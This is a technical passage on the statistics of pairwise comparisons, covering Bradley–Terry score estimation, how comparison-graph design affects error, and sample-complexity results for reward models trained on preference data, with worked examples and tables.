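The Fisher information for the whole list is the same matrix with each comparison weighted by its $p(1-p)$. Inverting it gives the variance of any estimated score difference. Han, Luo and Xu use electrical networks to explain an easier way to do the calculation by hand. Each link acts as a resistor with resistance $1/(n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}))$. The variance of the estimated difference between two items is approximately the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network. Resistances in a row add up, while for separate routes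 side by side, the conductances (one divided by the resistance) add up.

In the three-response example, the fitted probability on each link is 0.7, so each link has a resistance of $1/(10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.476$. The variance of the estimated difference between A and C is twice that, which gives a standard error of 0.98. The estimated difference was 1.69, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.6. Because the interval includes zero, twenty labels are not quite enough to rule out that C is as good as A.

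#### Ten equally good items

One way to allocate 450 comparisons among ten items with equal true scores is to arrange the items in a chain and compare each only with its neighbours.

- The chain has nine links, with 50 comparisons on each.
- Each link has a resistance of $1/(50 \times 0.25) = 0.08$.
- Nine links in a row have a resistance of 0.72, so the standard error between the two end items is $\sqrt{0.72}$, or about 0.85.

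Another option is to compare all 45 pairs ten times each.

- The direct link between any two items has a resistance of $1/(10 \times 0.25) = 0.4$, which is a conductance of 2.5.
- Each of the other eight items provides a two-step route with a resistance of 0.8, which is a conductance of 1.25. Links among those eight make no difference, because by symmetry no current flows through them.
- The total conductance is $2.5 + 8 \times 1.25 = 12.5$. The variance is $1/12.5 = 0.08$, and the standard error is about 0.28.

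With the chain, the estimated chance that one end item beats the other could easily be from 16% to 84%, although the true chance is 50%. Comparing all pairs narrows the range to between 36% and 64%. The ten direct comparisons supply only a fifth of the information about a pair, and the rest comes from comparing each of the two items with the others.

A third design compares one reference item with each of the other nine, 50 times each.

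| Design | Fiedler value | Standard error, directly compared pair | Standard error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4.9 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| One reference item | 50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| All pairs | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

For $n$ equally good items and $N$ comparisons in total, the standard error of the score difference between any two items is $2\sqrt{(n-1)/N}$ when evaluators compare all pairs equally often. If they compare only neighboring items in a chain, the standard error between the two ends is $2(n-1)/\sqrt{N}$. Comparing all pairs equally often gives as much information about any one pair as $N/(n-1)$ direct comparisons would. Telling a 60% preference from a tie takes about 97 direct comparisons, so doing this for any chosen pair among ten nearly equal items takes about $97 \times 9 = 873$ comparisons in total. Testing each of the 45 pairs separately would take about 4,365.

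The Arena dataset has 136,000 comparisons among 53 models. If the models were equally good and the comparisons evenly spread, the difference between any two models' scores would have a standard error of about 0.04 in log-odds, which is small enough to distinguish a 52% preference from a tie. Real leaderboards are less even, so some pairs have larger errors.

These standard errors are large-sample approximations. For equally good items, the Fiedler value $\lambda_2$ gives only an upper bound of $8/\lambda_2$ on the variance of any pair's estimated score difference. The bound is exact when evaluators compare all pairs equally often (0.08), but for the chain it is 1.63, more than twice the true maximum of 0.72.

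### Bounds that hold for any design

The calculation above assumes that the true scores are known, which they never are in practice. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved limits that do not depend on knowing them. Their results are minimax bounds, which describe how well the best possible method can do when the true scores are as unfavourable as possible. They assume that someone fixes the pairs in advance, that the labels are independent, and that all true scores lie between $-B$ and $B$ for some known $B$. Once $N$ is large enough, the average squared error per item for the best method satisfies

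$$c\,\frac{n}{N} \;\le\; \text{average squared error} \;\le\; \frac{C_B}{\lambda_2},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $C_B$ depends only on $B$. Maximum likelihood, with the scores restricted to the known range, achieves the upper bound.

When evaluators compare all pairs equally often, $\lambda_2 = 2N/(n-1)$, so the two bounds differ only by a constant factor. No other design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The lower bound also means that average accuracy depends on the number of comparisons per item. Twice as many items need about twice as many comparisons to reach the same average accuracy, even though they form about four times as many pairs.

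For other designs, Shah and colleagues worked out how the error grows with the length of the list. The table gives their results per item, ignoring constants.

| Design | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| All pairs | $n/N$ |
| One reference item | $n/N$ |
| A few links per item, with no bottleneck (an expander graph) | $n/N$ |
| Square grid | Between $n/N$ and $n^2/N$ |
| Chain or ring | Between $n^2/N$ and $n^3/N$ |
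| Two dense clusters joined by one link | Between $n^2/N$ and $n^3/N$ |

"Optimal" in this theory means optimal up to a constant factor. The design with one reference item is optimal in this sense, but in the ten-item example its standard error for most pairs was 0.40 instead of 0.28.

The expander graph is the most useful of these designs for long lists. Comparing every pair of 1,000 items once takes 499,500 comparisons, while comparing each item with ten well-chosen others takes 5,000. A developer with a small budget can therefore skip most pairs and still get the best rate.

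Where the table gives a range, the upper and lower bounds do not meet. For a chain of equally good items, the large-sample calculation gives about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^2/N$, so the lower end of the range is right in that case. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, narrowed this gap by using the resistance of the graph instead of the Fiedler value. They proved that if each linked pair is compared $k$ times, and $k$ is large enough, the relative error of the best method grows with the square root of the resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

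A poor design does much less harm if the only goal is to predict new labels for pairs that evaluators have already compared. Shah and colleagues proved that the squared error in the score differences, averaged over the comparisons made, is proportional to $n/N$ for every connected graph. This is why the directly compared pairs have the same standard error in all three designs for ten items, and why a chain's extra error is in the pairs that nobody compared directly.

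Sports leagues have the same problem. American college football teams, for example, play mostly within their own conferences, so the comparison graph has dense clusters with few links between them. *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (Osting, 2012) argues that replacing some games within conferences with games between them would improve the rankings.

### Lists that grow

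On a large leaderboard or chess site, new items arrive along with new comparisons, so the number of unknown scores grows with the data. The standard theory of maximum likelihood does not cover this case. In a problem of this kind described by Neyman and Scott, the maximum likelihood estimate does not converge to the true value as the data grows.

Simons and Yao (1999), in *Asymptotics when the number of parameters tends to infinity*, proved that this problem does not arise in the Bradley–Terry model when every pair of items has the same fixed number of comparisons, even if that number is one. Each new item is compared with every existing item, so the number of comparisons per item grows with the list. They also proved that the errors approach a normal distribution, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. That result requires the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest to grow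 more slowly than $n^{1/10}/(\log n)^{1/5}$. This is a severe limit, since the expression less than doubles between a thousand items and a million.

Comparing every pair is impractical for long lists, so later papers examined how many pairs could be left out. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) analysed a different way of calculating the scores. A walker moves at random from item to item along the links of the comparison graph, and is more likely to move from $i$ to $j$ the more often $j$ has beaten $i$. An item's estimated strength is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. In the three-response example, the walker moves from A to B at a rate proportional to 0.3 and from B to A at a rate proportional to 0.7. In the long run it makes each of these moves equally often, so it must spend $7/3$ as much time at A as at B. It must also spend $7/3$ as much time at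 B as at C. The shares are 62%, 27% and 11%, which have the same ratios as the maximum likelihood strengths.

Negahban and colleagues assumed independent labels and the same number of comparisons for every compared pair. They proved that if the pairs are chosen at random, slightly more than $n \log n$ comparisons are enough to drive the error toward zero as the list grows. With fewer than about $\tfrac{1}{2}n\log n$ random pairs, or about 3,500 for 1,000 items, some item will probably never be compared, so no method could place it. For other connected graphs, the number of comparisons in their theorem also depends on a version of the Fiedler value. In their simulations, the random walk was as accurate as maximum likelihood.

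Their theorem concerns the average error, which can be small for a long list even if a few scores are badly wrong. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, proved a stronger property called uniform consistency, which means that even the largest error goes to zero. They assumed that each pair has the same chance of being compared and that the ratio of the largest to the smallest strength stays bounded. For $n$ items, that chance can be as low as $(\log n)^3/n$. Below $\log n/n$ the comparison graph tends to be disconnected, so there was little room for improvement. Chen, Gao and Zhang later reduced the requirement to a constant multiple of $\log n/n$.

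Uniformly consistent estimates can still converge slowly in practice. In simulations by Han, Ye and colleagues with 1,000 equally good items and about 330 comparisons per item, the largest relative error in any item's strength averaged 48%. With 15,000 items and about 889 comparisons per item, it averaged 32%. When they gave each of the 1,000 items only about seven comparisons, none of the 1,000 repetitions had a finite solution.

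Most of this work assumes that links are spread evenly over the list, which is rarely true of real data. Han, Luo and Xu removed that restriction in October 2026. They fix any connected graph in advance and assume that the spread of true scores stays bounded and that $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 1/n^2$, every pair of items satisfies

$$\text{error in } s_i - s_j \;\le\; C\left(\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}\right),$$

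where $C$ is a constant and $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two items when each comparison counts as one unit of conductance. The term with $R_{ij}$ is close to the standard error in the ten-item example, multiplied by $\sqrt{\log n}$ because the bound has to hold for every pair at once. The other term allows for weak links elsewhere in the graph. If each pair is compared with its own probability, the result guarantees uniform consistency as long as the smallest of those probabilities is much larger than $(\log n)^2/n$. Some pairs can be compared far more often than others.

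This bound describes how the error behaves in long lists and isn't suited to planning a small study. For the chain of ten items with 450 comparisons, $(\log n)^2/\lambda_2$ is about 1.1 even before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The direct calculation is much more informative, giving a standard error of 0.85.

### Why a wide spread of scores costs more

Evaluators almost always agree when one item is much better than the other, so each label carries little information about the size of the gap. The table shows how many direct comparisons it takes to reduce the standard error of a score difference to 0.5.

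| Margin | Chance that the better item wins | Information per label | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 39 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 227 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 1,622 |

A few comparisons are still enough to tell which item is better, but measuring how much better takes many more. With a margin of 4, the better item wins six out of six comparisons about 90% of the time, and six straight wins are enough to reject a tie at 95% confidence.

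A wide spread in item strengths also makes it more likely that the data have no finite solution. Han, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 items with about 21 comparisons each. They found no finite solution in 0.3% of runs when all the items were equally strong, 7% when the strongest item was 10 times as strong as the weakest, and 48% when it was 100 times as strong.

In the bounds by Shah and colleagues, the factor $C_B$ allows for the largest gap between any two items on the list. For large $B$ it grows roughly like $e^{4B}$, whichever pairs the evaluators compare. This is often far too pessimistic, because evaluators may never compare the best item with the worst. Suppose two items have a margin of 4 and a third lies halfway between them. Comparing the outer two directly 100 times estimates their margin with a standard error of 0.75. Comparing each of them with the middle item 50 times reduces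 the standard error to 0.62, because closer contests are more informative.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) bases its bound on the Fisher information matrix, which accounts for the comparison graph and the score gaps between compared items together. In the paper's main example, $n$ items have scores evenly spaced between $-B$ and $B$, and evaluators compare each item only with those up to $W$ places away. The factor $e^{4B}$ in the earlier bound then becomes $e^{4BW/n}$. With $B = 3$, 100 items and $W = 10$, the factor falls from about 163,000 to 3.3. The method does not require knowing $B$ in advance.

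Both factors come from upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they do not predict the actual error. Bong and Rinaldo checked the pattern in simulations with 100 items and five comparisons per linked pair. As the spread grew, the measured error followed the new bound much more closely than the old one. However, their theorem requires a better-connected graph than is needed for a solution to exist, and its error measure compresses large errors. When errors are large, the bound by Shah and colleagues can be stronger.

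### What the theory assumes about the labels and the pairs

The results for connected graphs depend on the assumption that score differences add up. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers weaker models, including one in which the better item always wins with the same probability, however small the gap. Two items adjacent in the ranking then have the same chance as each other of beating any third item, so only a direct comparison can separate them. If many pairs have no direct comparison, a connected graph is no longer enough for consistency.

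All the sample sizes above also hold only for independent labels. Suppose each labeller judges the same pair ten times and any two of those labels have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$ times as large as it would be without the correlation, so 97 labels carry about as much information as 35 independent ones. Collecting more labels from the same few people therefore helps less than the formulas imply.

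The usual analysis assumes that pairs are chosen independently of the items' strengths, but Fang and colleagues point out that the two may be connected in real data. The theorems for fixed graphs also apply when a developer pairs items of similar quality, as in Bong and Rinaldo's example, if the developer chooses the pairs before seeing any of the labels used to fit the scores.

Choosing pairs in response to those same labels can make the 95% test unreliable. If a developer keeps comparing two tied items until the result passes the test, they will wrongly find a difference much more than 5% of the time. Bong and Rinaldo note that a system that pairs items using its latest estimates would naturally produce the kind of graph they studied, but they leave the theory of such systems to future work.

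## What makes a preference model accurate on responses it has not seen?

Evaluators on a chatbot leaderboard can judge the same chatbot thousands of times. In preference data for language models, most responses appear in only one pair, and the responses a policy will write later don't appear at all. A preference model can score these new responses only by the features they share with responses in the data. For example, if evaluators tended to choose answers that showed their working, the model can learn to score such answers higher, including ones nobody has compared.

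Statisticians already had a model that lies between these two cases. In the version Fang and colleagues describe, each item has its own score plus a weighted sum of its features. A preference model drops the item's own score and usually replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Such a model can work with very few items. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among just 80 images. On test images, the network ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 92% of the time.

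Comparisons help a preference model score a new response only if the compared responses differed in the features that distinguish the new one. Most of the theory in this area is about measuring whether they did.

### Scores that are a weighted sum of features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The features $\phi(x,y)$ are $d$ numbers that a fixed function computes from the prompt $x$ and response $y$. For a language model, the features would be the network's output just before its final layer, and training would adjust only the weights $\theta$. Developers normally train the rest of the network too, which changes the features, but the analysis does not cover this. It also assumes that the true scores have the same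 form, with weights $\theta^*$, and that evaluators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The covariance matrix of these differences,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top,$$

records how much the compared responses differed in each feature and combination of features. If they differed in every direction, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

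$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

If the data never varied along some direction, the same result holds after adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and a matching term to the bound.

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the score differences, averaged over the pairs in the training data. The right side depends on the number of features, not the number of responses, so it doesn't matter that most responses appear only once. Here $\gamma$ equals $1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$, where $L$ and $B$ are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. This is the information in a label when the score difference is $LB$. If $LB$ is 5, then $1/\gamma^2$ is about 22,600, compared with 16 if all scores were equal, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the range of scores grows.

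The error is an average over the collected pairs, so it can be small even when the scores of other responses are badly wrong. Suppose responses have two features, correctness and length. In 990 of 1,000 comparisons, the two responses differ by one unit of correctness and have the same length. In the other ten, they differ by one unit of length and are equally correct. If all the true scores are close together, each label carries information of 0.25.

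- The weight on correctness has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{990 \times 0.25}$, or 0.06.
- The weight on length has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10 \times 0.25}$, or 0.63.
- The root-mean-square error over the collected pairs is about 0.09.
- For a new pair that differs by five units of length, the score difference has a standard error of about 3.2.

This bound assumes that comparisons are independent, but pairs taken from the same ranking are not. Kadıoğlu and colleagues point out that two earlier analyses of learning from features hold only if each item appears in a single pair. They removed this restriction for linear scores and normally distributed features. Up to constants and logarithms, $d/\epsilon^2$ items are enough to recover the direction of $\theta^*$ with error $\epsilon$. With $N$ items, about $dN\log^3 N/\epsilon^2$ comparisons of randomly chosen pairs are enough. Fewer comparisons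 might also work, since the theorem gives no lower bound.

### Why trusting the estimate can fail

A policy trained to maximise the scores moves towards the responses with the highest estimated scores, including any that are high by chance. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true scores of 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Evaluators compare A with B 999 times and C with B once. C has a 50% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, its maximum likelihood score rises to the highest value the developer allows, and a policy that picks the response with the highest estimate picks C. On average this policy loses half a point of true score, and even another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce that loss.

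Zhu and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can persist at every sample size. They constructed a problem with four responses and linear scores in which the policy that picks the response scored highest by the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, for every $n$ greater than 1. The estimated weights still meet the error bound above, but that bound only loosely limits errors in directions where the compared responses rarely differed, and the policy's choice can depend on those directions.

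Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate, which works as follows.

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Find all the weights that lie within the error bound of the fitted ones. The true weights are among them with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Calculate each policy's average score under the least favourable of these weights.
4. Choose the policy for which this worst-case average is highest.

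For linear scores, the worst case has an exact formula. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ produces, and $f$ for the size of the error bound. The pessimistic value of the policy is then

$$(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|,$$

where $v$ is a fixed reference vector. The subtracted term is large when the policy's responses differ from the reference in ways that the comparisons rarely tested.

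A simplified version of the calculation gives the right answer in the three-response example. At 95% confidence, the 999 comparisons show that A's score is at least 0.88 above B's. C's single win shows only that its score is at most 2.9 below B's, since a response 2.9 below B would still win 5% of the time. A's lower limit is higher than C's, so the pessimistic policy picks A.

The loss of the pessimistic policy, compared with the best policy $\pi^*$, is at most

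$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\big\|.$$

The loss therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ as long as the last factor stays bounded, which is the coverage condition. This condition concerns only the best policy's responses, so the comparisons can neglect bad responses without harm. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. If evaluators hardly ever compared the best response, as might have happened with C, the pessimistic policy will usually miss it. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, among problems with the same level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

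The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the weight on the second feature but none about the weight on the first. The data therefore appear to cover neither response when $v = 0$, but setting $v = (1, 0)$ cancels the shared feature, and coverage is then good. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

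The algorithm can't be applied directly when the score comes from a neural network whose layers are all trained. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty serves the same purpose. It does so only partly, because it depends on how probable a response was under the starting policy, not on how often evaluators compared responses like it. These two quantities are similar if the compared responses came from the starting policy, but less so if they came from older models or people.

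### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two quantities, the margin and connectivity, that determine how often a preference model puts two new responses in the right order. The margin is a property of the true scores. Connectivity depends on the comparisons, the responses the model will be used on and the kind of model.

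Their analysis starts from a fixed true score $r^*$ and a way of generating comparisons that is consistent with it. For each prompt, the rejected response comes from a distribution $p_-$ and the chosen one from another distribution, $p_+$, where

$$p_+(y \mid x) = e^{r^*(x,y)}\,p_-(y\mid x).$$

A response with a true score of $\ln 3$ is therefore three times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones. The labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores $r^*$, whatever $p_-$ is, so changing $p_-$ changes which responses appear in the data but not the scores the model should learn.

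$\Delta_r$ is the difference between the scores that a function $r$ gives to two responses to the same prompt. Accuracy here is the probability that $\Delta_r$ has the same sign as the true margin $\Delta_{r^*}$ when the two responses are drawn independently from a test distribution $Q$. Held-out accuracy instead measures agreement with evaluators' labels. If every pair had a true margin of 0.4, a model that ordered every pair correctly would have 100% accuracy but only about 60% held-out accuracy.

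An error in the model's estimate of the margin between two responses cannot reverse their order if it is smaller than the true margin. If the true margin is 2 and the estimate is off by 1.5, the estimate is either 0.5 or 3.5, and both give the right order. The same error could reverse a pair with a true margin of 0.5.

#### How connectivity is defined

Connectivity compares how far two candidate models can disagree on the training pairs and on new responses. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of score functions that the model could learn, and let $\tilde P$ be the distribution of the pairs compared in training, ignoring who won. Then

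$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_Q[f-g]},$$

where the variance is across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If this number is close to zero, there are two score functions that nearly agree on every training pair and yet differ greatly on the test responses. The labels can't show which one is right.

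When a fixed list of $m$ items is tested uniformly, connectivity equals $m$ times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, with each link weighted by its share of the comparisons. For the ten-item designs in the previous section, connectivity is 0.11 for the chain, 1.1 for comparing every item with a single reference item, and 2.2 for comparing all pairs.

For linear scores, it is the smallest eigenvalue of

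$$\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_P\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_P$ is the covariance of feature differences in the training pairs and $\Sigma_Q$ is the corresponding matrix for the test distribution. For each combination of features, this compares how much the training pairs vary with how much the test responses vary, and takes the worst case. In the example with correctness and length, suppose that half of the test pairs differ by one unit in correctness and half by one unit in length. The ratio is $0.99/0.5$ for correctness and $0.01/0.5$ for length, so the connectivity is 0.02. This is a stricter requirement than Zhu's coverage condition, which needs good coverage only of the best policy's average features.

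A more flexible model can't have higher connectivity than a simpler model it includes, because it allows more pairs of functions to disagree. So if connectivity is low for linear scores, it is no higher for any larger network that can represent the same linear functions.

#### The error and accuracy bounds

Pukdee and colleagues assume that the true score is one of the functions in $\mathcal{H}$, that all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, and that the $n$ comparisons are independent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted model $\hat r$ then satisfies

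$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}\,c_B}\left(\mathfrak{R} + M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in $\mathcal{H}$ can fit random labels on the training pairs. $M_B$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison. $c_B$ is the information in a label at the largest possible score difference, $2B$.

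The average squared error in the margins is at most the sum of the model's capacity to fit noise and a sampling-error term, divided by connectivity and by the information in the least informative label. For many kinds of model, the capacity term $\mathfrak{R}$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so does the bound. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed error itself takes 16 times as many comparisons. Under Zhu's bound for the linear case, halving the guaranteed error on the collected pairs takes only four times as many. Both are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller or shrink at a different rate.

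If no function in $\mathcal{H}$ matches the true score, the bound has two additional terms that do not shrink with more comparisons, and one of them is larger when connectivity is low.

The accuracy bound follows from the error bound. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_Q\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $D$ is a constant and "complexity" stands for the rest of the error bound. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second limits the share of pairs whose error reaches $k$, because a squared error with a given average cannot often be far above it. Suppose 90% of test pairs have margins of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.1. At most 10% of pairs can have an error of 1 or more, so the accuracy is at least 80%.

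Wide margins raise the first term of this formula, but they also require a larger $B$, which makes $c_B$ smaller. Increasing $B$ from 1 to 3 reduces $c_B$ from 0.105 to 0.0025, which makes the error bound more than 40 times as large.

### Tests of the theory

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial problem in which they knew every true score. Sixteen random vectors served as both prompts and responses. A two-layer neural network generated the true scores, which were between −1 and 1, and they trained a second network with the same structure on the comparisons.

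One experiment tested the effect of margins by replacing each prompt's true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest margin 0.125. When data were scarce, models trained on comparisons generated from the evenly spaced scores were substantially more accurate than those trained on comparisons from the original scores. The gap narrowed with more comparisons and was widest for the pairs whose original margins were smallest. At a margin of 0.125, the better response has only a 53% chance of winning, so a model can learn an order from labels that are individually close to coin flips.

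In the test of easy and hard negatives, the probability of drawing a rejected response was proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$, where $r^*$ is the response's score. A negative $\alpha$ favours low-scoring responses (easy negatives), and a positive $\alpha$ favours high-scoring ones (hard negatives).

| $\alpha$ | Typical rejected response | Estimated connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| −16 | Almost always low-scoring | 0.03 |
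| −4 | Mostly low-scoring | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | Slightly below average | 3.97 |
| 0 | Drawn uniformly | 3.28 |
| 4 | Mostly high-scoring | 0.49 |
| 16 | Almost always high-scoring | 0.006 |

Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. This is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure, and the functions that are hardest to tell apart may be unrelated to the true score.

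These results do not apply directly to the common practice of pairing a strong answer with a deliberately weak one. The experiment's design requires the chosen responses to follow $p_+$, which is never very different from $p_-$ when scores lie between −1 and 1, so when almost all the rejected responses scored low, the chosen ones did too. The experiment therefore shows the harm of leaving part of the score range out of the data. This can happen with easy or hard negatives, but it is a different problem from how far apart the two responses in a pair are.

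In another test, Pukdee and colleagues multiplied all the true scores by a constant and then chose $p_-$ to maximize connectivity. Higher connectivity improved accuracy when the scores were widely spread. It made no difference when the scores were very close together, because the margins were too small to learn.

#### Four real datasets

The team also trained preference models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets: UltraFeedback, which has general instructions with AI labels; HH-RLHF, which is Anthropic's dataset; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety; and SHP, which comes from Reddit discussions. They kept the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and trained only a linear layer on top, as in Zhu's theory. They tested every model on the same pairs from UltraFeedback.

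| Training data | Margin | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins, but it did better than the two datasets with a large share of safety comparisons, which had much lower connectivity to the test pairs. UltraFeedback did best, with larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a model needs both large margins and high connectivity.

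This is weak evidence for the theory. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of two quantities, and the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than the one trained on HH-RLHF, though PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity. The margins are differences between learned scores, because the true scores are unknown. Another preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the test labels, so accuracy means agreement with that model. The datasets also reflect different ideas of what makes a response better, so a model trained to prefer safe responses could score poorly on a test of general helpfulness even if its comparisons covered every relevant feature.

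The version of the connectivity measure used here equals 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution. UltraFeedback should have been close to 1, but its estimate was 0.0009, below SHP's. Part of the gap probably comes from estimating a smallest eigenvalue in several thousand dimensions from only 10,000 pairs. The estimates may still be useful for comparing datasets, but their absolute values mean little.

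### Guarantees for neural networks

The linear theory assumes good features already exist. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) let the network learn the whole score function. They measure regret, the average true score lost by picking the response the network scores highest. Their result depends on several assumptions.

- The true score is bounded and changes smoothly with its $d$ inputs. A number $\beta$ measures the smoothness and is roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated.
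- Every prompt has the same finite set of possible responses, and the comparisons connect them well. The Fiedler value of the comparison graph, with links measured as shares of the data, has to stay above a fixed positive number.
- Evaluators have clear preferences for most prompts. The share of prompts on which the best response beats some given alternative with a probability within $t$ of one half is at most proportional to $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. When $\alpha$ is zero this rules nothing out, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 close contests become very rare.
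- Training finds the network with the highest likelihood. The analysis doesn't consider whether gradient descent would do so.

With $N$ comparisons and a network of the right size, the regret is then at most proportional to

$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

ignoring logarithms. The bound combines two kinds of error. A network that is too small can't represent the true score, and one that is too large fits the noise in the labels, so the theorem prescribes a size that balances them.

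This rate slows sharply as the dimension $d$ grows. With ten inputs and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is $-1/21$ if preferences can be arbitrarily close, so halving the guaranteed regret takes about 2.1 million times as many comparisons. If preferences are almost always clear, the exponent approaches $-1/7$, and halving the regret takes about 128 times as many. With 100 inputs, it takes $2^{52}$ times as many even when preferences are clear. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, yet preference models learn from realistic amounts of data. The functions they learn must therefore have much more structure than smoothness alone, such as dependence on relatively few features that earlier training made available.

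The prescribed network is also unlike any developers build. For $d = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and 160,000 comparisons, the formulas give about 136,000 layers with a width of 45,600.

Luo and colleagues ran simulations with ten inputs, two possible responses and 16,384 training comparisons. As the networks grew, regret first fell and then rose, as the theory predicts. Many sizes came close to the lowest regret, so the exact size mattered much less than one might expect from the theorem.

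Luo and colleagues also replaced a share of the labels, from 10% to 80%, with nearly random ones, for which each response had a 40% to 60% chance of winning. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous labels. The simulation kept the number of comparisons fixed, so this result shows that clear labels are more useful than ambiguous ones for choosing the best response. Luo and colleagues also take it as support for removing ambiguous pairs from real datasets, but they didn't test whether a developer who already has those labels would do better without them.

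### How far the bounds help in practice

A developer cannot use any of these bounds to decide how many comparisons to buy. The proof by Pukdee and colleagues gives explicit constants, so their bound can be calculated. In their artificial problem with uniformly drawn rejected responses, scores lie between −1 and 1 and connectivity is about 3.3. With 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound on the average squared error is about 11 even without the complexity term, whereas giving every response the same score would produce an error of at most 4. The bound falls below 4 only after about 80,000 comparisons, for a problem with just sixteen prompts and sixteen responses. With the connectivity values from the real datasets, the bound would be thousands of times larger.

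The guaranteed rates also differ so much that they mainly reflect what each theorem assumes.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Comparisons needed to halve the guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, linear scores | Error on collected pairs | 4 times as many |
| Pukdee and colleagues, general models | Error on test pairs | 16 times as many |
| Luo and colleagues, ten inputs, $\beta=2$ | True score lost by picking the top response | 128 to 2.1 million times as many |

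Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure or increase the margin in practice, since the true score is what the developer is trying to learn. Learned margins are a poor substitute because training can enlarge them without making the ranking more accurate.

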